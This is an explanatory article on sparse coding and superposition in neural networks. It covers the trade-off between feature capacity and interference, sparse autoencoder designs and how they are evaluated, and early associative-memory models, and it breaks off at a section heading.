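# Sparse coding and the trade-off between capacity and interference in learned representations

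## What sparse and dense codes are, and what capacity and interference mean

Sparse coding represents information with a large set of elements, only a few of which are active at any one time. Neuroscientists use the idea to describe brains. Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks use it to explain why networks seem to represent more properties of their inputs than their layers have dimensions. Properties that share dimensions are harder to tell apart, so there is a trade-off between capacity, or how many properties a network can represent, and interference between them. Researchers still disagree about where trained networks fall on this trade-off and whether their codes are sparse at all.

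### Activations, features and directions

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each number in a layer's list is one neuron's activation on that input. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call the space containing the whole list activation space. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns every input into a point in 1,000 dimensions. The number of dimensions is the layer's width, $m$, and the list, written as a vector, is $h$.

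A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. Write $d$ for the number of features and $f_i$ for the value of feature $i$ on some input. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has a direction $w_i$ in activation space, and that the activation vector is (at least approximately) the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

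$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

If the French feature has the value 2, the vector contains two units of the French direction, whatever else it contains. The property itself may be a complicated function of the text, since only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give some evidence for this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point to neurons in image classifiers that respond cleanly to curves, and to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argue that linear features are convenient because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

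What counts as a feature is less settled. If any function of the input qualifies, then a mixture of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as either, which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand qualify, the definition excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a third definition, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition matters because any claim that a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on how one counts $d$.

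### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 Thorpe, writing about codes in the brain, devised an example with sixteen objects (four shapes, each in four colours) and a group of neurons that are each either on or off. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah later used this example in *Distributed Representations* (2023) to go through four ways the neurons can represent the objects.

A local code has one neuron per object: a red-triangle neuron, a red-square neuron and so on, sixteen in all. It is very flexible, although it looks wasteful. A red circle and a blue square can appear together without confusion, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any chosen set of objects, for instance black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

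A compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so eight neurons can represent sixteen objects, with two active for each object. This code loses the flexibility just described. A neuron in the next layer adds one weight for the colour and one for the shape. The totals for black circle and white triangle together contain the same four weights as the totals for black triangle and white circle together, so no threshold can have both of the first pair above it and both of the second pair below. Showing two objects at once also creates ambiguity, because a red circle with a blue square switches on the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle.

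A dense code needs only four neurons to represent the 16 objects, because four on/off neurons have $2^4 = 16$ patterns. If the assignment of patterns to objects is arbitrary, a linear readout cannot select most colours and shapes. Overlaying two objects causes a worse problem, because the combined pattern can be the one assigned to a third object. For example, overlaying 0011 and 0101 gives 0111, which represents a different object.

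Like the compositional code, Thorpe's mixed code uses separate neurons for colour and shape, but different colours can share neurons, and so can different shapes. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Green is represented by the combination A + B, which is a direction in activation space, rather than by any single neuron.

### Composition against superposition

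Olah argues that these codes involve two different strategies, composition and superposition, which compete for the same resource, so they don't fit on a single scale from "local" to "distributed". In composition, independent features combine to describe an object. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so features have to share neurons.

A layer can represent more features if it has to distinguish fewer combinations of them. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ possible activation patterns. If $n$ features can combine in every possible way, each of their $2^n$ combinations needs its own pattern, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the same neurons can represent $2^m$ features, though recovering them takes a nonlinear readout.

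A code can keep some compositional structure while sharing neurons between features, because only some combinations of features occur. The compositional code for coloured shapes has eight neurons and so 256 patterns, but single objects use only sixteen of them. No object is both red and green, so the mixed code can share neurons between those colours. A hundred features that combine freely need a hundred on/off neurons, but if at most two are ever active together, there are only 5,051 combinations, and thirteen neurons have enough patterns for all of them. This count doesn't show whether any simple readout could tell the patterns apart or whether training finds such codes. Olah presents the argument in an informal note, but the counting is elementary and doesn't depend on anything about trained networks.

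The example also shows why "capacity" needs a unit. The dense code has a capacity of sixteen if we count distinguishable patterns, but four if we count features that can be on or off independently. With continuous activations, the number of patterns has no limit unless we specify how precisely a neuron's value can be read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists seven quantities that are called capacity or serve as limits on it. Many apparent disagreements come from comparing two different quantities on this list.

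### Few active neurons or few active features

"Sparse" also has two meanings. In neuroscience it describes the activity of neurons. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a code as the average fraction of neurons active at once. A code is sparse if this fraction is small and dense if it is near one half. In work on superposition, "sparse" describes features. A code is sparse if few of its features are active on any one input, and dense if a large share of them, or of the underlying factors in the data, is active on most inputs. Two numbers describe this kind of sparsity: $k$, the number of features active at once, and $p$, the probability that a given feature is active. In a language model $p$ can be tiny. Elhage and colleagues observe that models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens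 (the word fragments that a language model reads).

The same code can be dense in one sense and sparse in the other. In Thorpe's dense code, about half of the neurons are on for a typical object, which is as dense as a code can be by the neuroscientists' measure. But if the code's features are the sixteen objects, exactly one feature is active at a time, so the code is very sparse by the other measure.

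Nor does busy neural activity require any sharing of dimensions. Take four neurons and four features, with the directions

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each feature on its own activates all four neurons, but the features do not interfere with one another because their directions are at right angles. More generally, Foldiak and Endres point out that if a linear function can compute an output from a code, another linear function can compute the same output after any invertible linear transformation of the code, even though the transformation may greatly change the fraction of active neurons. They raise the possibility of defining sparseness as the highest value that any such transformation can reach, so that it would not depend on the choice of axes.

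In some layers, the choice of axes hardly matters. For example, if we rotate all the vectors in a word embedding and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before. Counting the active neurons in such a layer is therefore not very informative. The axes do matter in a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, which is said to have a privileged basis, so it is at least meaningful to measure how sparse the neuron activity is there.

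### How overlap becomes interference

The simplest way to read feature $i$ back from $h$ is to choose a readout vector $v_i$ and take its inner product with $h$, that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Putting the sum for $h$ into this product gives

$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

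Shi and colleagues add a residual term for the part of $h$ that the features do not account for. Interference, or cross-talk, is the part of the reading that comes from other features. Each of those features contributes its value multiplied by the coefficient $v_i \cdot w_j$, which depends on the overlap between directions. Suppose every direction has length 1 and the readout vector is the feature's own direction, $v_i = w_i$. Then the signal is $f_i$, and each coefficient in the cross-talk is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions. This cosine is zero at a right angle and one half at 60 degrees, so a feature with the value 1 at 60 degrees adds 0.5 to the reading.

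An $m$-dimensional space can have at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. Changing the readout vectors can redistribute the resulting cross-talk among features, but cannot remove it for every feature while keeping every signal.

The harm from overlap depends on how often the overlapping features are active. If features are independent and each takes the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the cross-talk in the reading above has variance $p(1-p)$ times the sum of the squared overlaps. The variance of the feature being read is also $p(1-p)$, so making features rarer reduces the cross-talk but doesn't improve the ratio of signal to cross-talk. Sparsity helps when a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU with a threshold, removes small or negative readings.

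Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate this. The overlap between any two is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose each active feature has the value 1. If one feature is active, the three readings are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and a ReLU turns them into $1, 0, 0$, which matches the input exactly. If two are active, the readings are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$, and the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, just as it is when no features are active.

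That last failure is different because no readout could repair it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with the values $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon pink with $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. If at most two of the three colours can be present, every point again has a single interpretation, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

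Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto and colleagues give a stricter definition, which requires that each feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder recover every feature with a squared error below a small fraction of that feature's variance. Without the second condition, one could draw a million arrows in a plane and claim a million features. Prieto and colleagues also warn against treating cross-talk as pure noise. When features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do in text, one feature's contribution to the reading of the other can push that reading in the right direction.

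### Polysemantic neurons without overlap

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons are common in language models, and superposition was proposed largely to explain them. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. However, neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons, as an example with two neurons can show.

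Let feature 1 lie along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second's, so that each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1)$$

The first neuron's activation is now $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$ and the second's is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But $w_1 \cdot w_2 = \tfrac12(-1 + 1) = 0$, so there is no cross-talk and no superposition. For example, if $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$, the activations are about 1.41 and 2.83, and the inner products of that activation vector with $w_1$ and $w_2$ are exactly 3 and 1. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that definitions should refer to feature directions, whose inner products don't change under rotation, rather than to neurons.

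Polysemantic neurons are somewhat better evidence of superposition in a layer with a privileged basis, because Elhage and colleagues expect an incentive there for features to line up with neurons. When features don't line up, superposition is one of several possible explanations.

### Three views of learned codes

According to the sparse-packing view, a trained layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, and interference between them stays tolerable because only a few are active on any input. If this is right, a good enough method should find those features.

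Others hold that learned codes are dense or structured. A large share of the underlying factors may be active on most inputs. Alternatively, the features may be so strongly correlated that their arrangement follows the statistics of the data, and their overlaps help as often as they hurt. In either case, a list of independent, rarely active directions would describe the layer poorly, even if it reproduced the activations fairly well.

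According to the remaining, more skeptical view, a method that can only return sparse combinations of directions will return them for many kinds of data, whether or not the network uses those directions. A neuron may also respond to two features by chance, because of its starting weights, even if the layer had plenty of room to represent them separately.

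## How sparse features are estimated from a network's activations

We can record a trained network's activation vectors on many inputs, but we don't know a layer's feature directions or the value of each feature. If we knew the directions, we would only need a good readout to find the values. The most common methods, which derive from a model of vision, estimate directions and values together by assuming that few features are active on any one input.

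### Sparse coding

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions, angles and scales. They modelled each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns, and looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild any patch using only a few at a time.

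The same method works on activation vectors. Let the columns $D_1, \dots, D_N$ of a matrix $D$ be candidate directions, which together form the dictionary, and let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be their coefficients. (The letters differ from $w$ and $f$ because these are estimates, which may or may not match the network's own directions and values.) In its most common form, sparse coding gives each vector $h$ the cost

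$$E = \tfrac12 \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |z_i|$$

and looks for the dictionary and coefficients with the lowest average cost. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a smaller total. Olshausen and Field tried this penalty and two others, $\log(1+z^2)$ and $-e^{-z^2}$, with similar results. The lengths of the directions also need a constraint. Otherwise one could double every direction and halve every coefficient, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most later methods fix each length at 1.

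Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the best coefficients for each vector while the dictionary stays fixed. The second keeps those coefficients fixed and moves the dictionary slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns looked like short edges, much like the ones the neurons prefer. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly did not resemble what any known neuron prefers.

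In that experiment, the dictionary had fewer patterns than a patch has pixels (192 against 256). *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. Principal component analysis can return at most $m$ directions from an $m$-dimensional layer, so it cannot list all the features of a layer that holds more than $m$.

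### What the penalty selects

When there are more directions than dimensions, many sets of coefficients rebuild the same vector. Take the three unit directions at 120 degrees in a plane, with the first along the horizontal axis, and let $h = (1, 0)$. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number $c$ to every coefficient changes nothing. Every

$$z = (1 + c,\; c,\; c)$$

therefore rebuilds $h$ exactly. The L1 penalty is proportional to $|1+c| + 2|c|$. This equals 1 at $c = 0$, grows as $1 + 3c$ for positive $c$, and is $1 + |c|$ for $c$ between $-1$ and 0 (below $-1$ it is larger still). Among the exact reconstructions, the penalty therefore selects $c = 0$, with one active coefficient. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would select $c = -\tfrac13$ instead, giving $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, with all three active.

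Whether $c = 0$ is correct depends on how the vector arose. In the earlier colour example, dark red and salmon pink share a point in the plane, and the L1 penalty selects dark red for both. If the data contain many salmon pinks, the method will produce a sparse code that misidentifies them as dark reds.

### Iterative soft thresholding

With the dictionary fixed, the coefficients still take some finding. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, analysed a simple procedure that repeats one step:

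$$z \;\leftarrow\; T_{\lambda/L}\!\left( z + \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (h - Dz) \right), \qquad T_\theta(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \theta,\, 0)$$

The difference $h - Dz$ is the part of the vector that the current coefficients leave unexplained. Multiplying it by $D^\top$ measures how well each direction matches that remainder, and the step adds a fraction $1/L$ of the match to each coefficient. The function $T$ then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/L$ and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The constant $L$ has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, or the steps could overshoot. Daubechies and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to a minimum of the cost. (In their version the threshold is half the penalty weight, because their squared error has no factor of $\tfrac12$.)

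For the three directions, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so we can use $L = 2$. We set $\lambda = 0.1$ and start from zero. The matches are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Dividing them by $L$ gives $(0.5, -0.25, -0.25)$, and applying the threshold $\lambda/L = 0.05$ leaves $(0.45, -0.2, -0.2)$. All three coefficients are active after this first step, but the second and third shrink to zero over the following steps, and the procedure converges to $(0.9, 0, 0)$.

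The solution has the right coefficient active, but the coefficient is 0.9 rather than 1. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the objective for each unit of coefficient, so the objective is lowest when a little of the vector is left unexplained. This bias is called shrinkage, and it is one reason for several of the later designs.

The repeated steps also make overlapping directions compete. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe two nearly identical edge detectors and an image whose edge fits the first one best. A good code turns on only the first. A single pass that compares the image with each detector turns both on, because neither coefficient depends on the other. For example, suppose two unit directions are 20 degrees apart and the input is a unit vector along the first. Its dot products with them are 1 and 0.94. Subtracting a threshold of 0.1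 from each leaves 0.9 and 0.84, whereas the full iterative search with $\lambda = 0.1$ ends at 0.9 and 0.

Gregor and LeCun wanted to compute sparse codes fast enough for object recognition. They built a network whose layers copied a few steps of the iterative search for a code, then trained its matrices to predict the code that the full search would reach. Their best version matched the error of a leading search method with about a tenth of the computation, and kept some of the competition between features.

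### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes further and uses a single pass. It computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + a$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, the rows of $U$ are readout vectors, and $b$ and $a$ are constant offsets. The connection with the search is direct. Start iterative thresholding at $z = 0$, forbid negative coefficients and stop after one step. The result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac1L D^\top h - \tfrac{\lambda}{L})$, which is the SAE formula with $U = \tfrac1L D^\top$ and every entry of $b$ equal to $-\lambda/L$. An SAE keeps this form but learns $U$, $b$, $D$ and $a$ together, by gradient descent on the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Researchers call the first formula the encoder and the second the decoder. In the terms used here it is the encoder that acts as the readout, since it recovers coefficients from an activation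 vector. Its units are latents.

Learning $U$ separately from $D$ makes up for part of what the single pass loses. For the two directions 20 degrees apart, giving the second latent a row of $U$ at right angles to the first direction would stop the first direction from activating it. But once there are more directions than dimensions, no choice of $U$ can remove every overlap. Researchers accept this mainly because a search for every token would be slow with dictionaries of millions of latents. According to Shi and colleagues, the designers of early SAEs also argued that a network has to read its own features with simple operations, so a feature that only an iterative search can find may be of no use to it. That is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody had tested it when the argument appeared.

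SAE designs differ mainly in how the encoder selects the active latents. Suppose three latents have the values 1.0, 0.3 and 0.05 before this selection.

| Encoder | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | subtract a threshold (here 0.1), then replace negative values with zero | 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK | keep the $K$ largest values (here $K = 1$) | 1.0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | keep values above a threshold (here 0.1) unchanged | 1.0, 0.3, 0 |

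The original L1 design is simple to train, and each latent can be active or inactive independently of the others. However, it shrinks every active value, and the experimenter can control the number of active latents only by trying different values of $\lambda$. The Gated SAE, an early fix, calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, at many sites it needed about half as many active latents as the L1 design for the same quality of reconstruction. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing the shrinkage. People who rated the latents without knowing which design had produced them found those from the two designs about equally interpretable.

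TopK drops the penalty altogether, so nothing shrinks the values, and exactly $K$ latents are active. But every input gets the same number, whether it is a comma or a dense line of code, and a latent can be set to zero just because others are stronger. TopK dictionaries can also contain many dead latents, which never become active and so never learn. In one large-scale study, Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. An extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, together with better initial weights for the encoder, cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so $K$ is only the average number of active latents per input.

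Neither method specifies how to choose $K$. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose choosing it for each input so that the length of the latent vector matches the length of the activation vector. The two lengths would agree if the directions were perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues bound the discrepancy when they are nearly so. For a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, though, the bound puts no upper limit on the length of the latent vector. For example, with the three directions in the plane, coefficients $(1, 1, 1)$ have a squared length of 3 but produce the zero vector. The rule therefore depends on such cancellations being rare in practice. Autoencoders using it reconstructed activations about as well as those using TopK, without needing to tune $K$.

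JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Training penalises this number directly. Because the number jumps when a value crosses its threshold and is flat everywhere else, gradient descent needs an artificial slope. The experimenter also has to tune a penalty weight again. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems by training with TopK and then replacing it with a fixed threshold that leaves $K$ latents active on average.

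### Layer, dictionary size, sparsity and data

The first choice is where to record activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. He and colleagues covered all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. At each layer they trained dictionaries on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder (a related method, explained below). They trained each in two sizes, for a total of 256 dictionaries.

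A dictionary describes only the site where it was trained. A direction that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the dictionaries of neighbouring layers can each learn the same direction. Crosscoders avoid this repetition by using latents that read from and write to several layers. Shi and colleagues report that a crosscoder on an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents, but that with large training budgets it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss.

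He and colleagues set the dictionary size $N$ to 8 and 32 times the layer's width, or about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, but $N$ is not an estimate of the number of features, $d$, because several latents can overlap or divide one feature between them. Larger dictionaries can also worsen absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on certain S-words because more specific latents represent them instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction in every design but made absorption worse in all except the Matryoshka SAE. That design requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, so general latents cannot rely on later, specialised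 ones. In its designers' own test, this cut an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

The experimenter also chooses the sparsity level. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs over a range of 20 to 200 active latents per token, where earlier studies had found the most interpretable latents. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active latents produced mixtures of correlated features, and too many produced a different kind of mixture. The chosen level does not measure how many features are active in the network, since an SAE with $K = 50$ has 50 active latents whether the network has 5 active features or 5,000.

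The training data determine which features a dictionary can find. A feature that is active on one token in a million appears about a thousand times in a billion tokens, and hardly ever in a small sample. To train their dictionaries, He and colleagues used a large mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens and left out the markers for the beginning and end of a text. They shuffled the activations because neighbouring positions in a document give similar vectors.

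Training SAEs on narrower data can help when studying a specific task. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. SAEs trained on examples of the task came close to a dictionary built by hand from the task's known attributes, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had tuned the task-specific SAEs more thoroughly.

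### How to read the usual scores

The first of the three standard scores is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and $\bar h$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the mean scores 0. He and colleagues divide by $\lVert h \rVert^2$ instead, without subtracting the mean, which can greatly raise the score. Suppose the mean vector has length 10 and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 1. A dictionary that always returns the mean then has an average squared error of 1 against an average squared length of 101, so it scores about 0.99 even though it has learned no features.

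Even with the mean removed, explained variance weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how much the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When the researchers instead trained an SAE to preserve the model's output and later activations, it used two latents for the same cluster.

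Loss recovered measures the effect on behaviour. Researchers run the model with $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and record its loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues compute

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the whole activation vector. The trouble is that zeros usually wreck the model, so almost anything looks good beside them. Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12. The score is then 0.95, although a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 would be a serious loss of ability. If the comparison uses the mean activation instead of zeros, and the loss in that case is 6, the same SAE scores 0.875. He and colleagues report the plain difference in loss, here 0.5, which is easier to interpret.

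The remaining score, $L_0$, is the average number of active latents per token. A lower $L_0$ makes the list of active latents easier to read, but those latents may not describe features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with $L_0 = 1$ by giving each vector its own direction, which would only catalogue the inputs. The average also doesn't show how activity is spread across latents, so an $L_0$ of 50 could include 20 latents that are active on nearly every token.

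Researchers usually plot reconstruction quality against $L_0$ and prefer the design with the better curve. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, since the two axes measure how compactly a dictionary describes the activations, not whether the dictionary's directions match the ones the network uses.

### Probes, transcoders and weight decomposition

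A linear probe starts from a property the researcher has named in advance, such as "the text is in French". It uses labelled examples to fit a vector $v$ and a constant so that $v \cdot h$ plus the constant predicts the label. This estimates how well a linear readout can recover the property. The readout vector $v$ need not equal the feature's direction $w$, because the best readout also tilts away from features that would interfere. A simple estimate of $w$ is the average activation on French text minus the overall average, though this includes anything else that tends to come with French.

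Probes cannot discover features that nobody has thought of, but they set a demanding standard for sparse dictionaries on properties that someone has named. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, using a model trained on chess games, probes scored 0.98 both at detecting properties of the board and at rebuilding its state, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48 and 0.85. The dictionaries had therefore captured only some of the information about the board that could be read from the activations. However, a probe can also read a property that the network never uses.

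A transcoder estimates a computation. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output, so it replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. If a later latent is already active, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to it through the residual stream is

$$z_i \,(D_i \cdot u)$$

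where $u$ is the later latent's row in its encoder. The inner product depends only on the weights, so one can compute it once for all inputs. But it is a fact about the approximation, and it holds for the original network only so far as the approximation is good. The evidence on that is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite one study in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs, and another in which they did strictly worse in six layers of a larger model.

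In 2025, researchers combined transcoders across layers into attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another on a single prompt. These graphs reproduce the model's output exactly, but only because they contain extra nodes for everything the transcoders miss. They also take the model's attention patterns as given.

Weight decomposition splits a network's trained weights, rather than its activations, into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and only a few should matter on any one input. In a 2026 demonstration, the largest that Shi and colleagues cover, researchers split about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that figure, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.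 In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is an advantage for anyone who wants to know how many parts a network has. However, the method is still unfinished. The same researchers searched for the worst case and found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

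### From word vectors to language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to learned representations before the SAE existed. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace this back through more than a decade of work on word embeddings. In a typical test, people see several words that score highly on one dimension, plus one that doesn't, and try to pick out the word that doesn't belong. Klindt and colleagues report that people in a 2015 study succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% of the time after sparse coding. By 2021, researchers had applied the method to every layer of BERT, an early transformer.

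Researchers first trained SAEs on small language models in 2023. Lee et al. mention Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, as one of the first. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on some of the largest models available. He et al. compare four projects from that year.

| Model | Where | Latents per dictionary | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | ReLU |
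| GPT-4 | one layer, five sixths of the way through | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million | TopK |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama 3.1 8B | every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, then a fixed threshold |

The experimenters chose these dictionary sizes. Shi and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. The team behind the Gemma dictionaries warned that many latents probably overlap, and that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features. Training at this scale also takes a lot of computation. The full Gemma collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

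### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many SAE designs were competing to reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, and researchers had begun to ask whether this produced better dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight tests, including how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description, and whether editing latents could change one fact without disturbing others. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight tests in the usual range of sparsity, although they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than rival designs. These tests measure something other than the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity that researchers had spent years improving.

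The tests also have problems. A 2026 audit of six of them, described by Shi and colleagues, scored the same dictionary repeatedly with different random seeds. The most stable scores typically varied by 0.2% and the least stable by 23%, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking. The auditors also built artificial data with known features and gave one test a dictionary that was perfect for a quarter of them, with their true directions and exact values. The test is meant to reward separating one concept from another, but it ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Other researchers found that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several popular scores.

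Simpler methods often outperform SAEs on practical tasks. In comparisons that Shi and colleagues collected, prompting, fine-tuning and probes were better than SAEs at steering a model's behaviour or detecting a concept. Logistic regression on the activations also beat probes built on SAE latents on average, even with scarce or noisy data. These results are evidence against using SAEs when the researcher already knows what to look for. They are less relevant to listing features that nobody has named, which is what researchers developed SAEs to do.

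## The case for sparse codes from models of associative memory

The methods in the last section assume sparsity to find features. An older argument for sparsity comes from theories of how many memories a network can store before they interfere with one another. In these theories, "sparse" means, as in neuroscience, that few neurons are active at once, and the memories that interfere are whole patterns of activity.

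### Storing patterns in shared connections

An associative memory returns a complete stored item when given part of it. The best-known model is from *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). It has $N$ neurons (in this section $N$ counts neurons, not latents), each of which is on or off and connects to all the others. A memory is a pattern of which neurons are on. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state and weakens it between any two that differ, so every pattern changes every connection.

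To recall a memory, we set the neurons to a cue and let them update one at a time in random order. Each neuron adds up the weights of its connections from the neurons that are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Hopfield showed that the network settles into a stable state if the connections are symmetric. With 30 neurons and five stored patterns, a cue with up to five wrong neurons led to the nearest memory more than 90% of the time.

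The other memories disturb recall because storing them also changed the connections. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half settled with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Adding more patterns eventually made all of them impossible to recall.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

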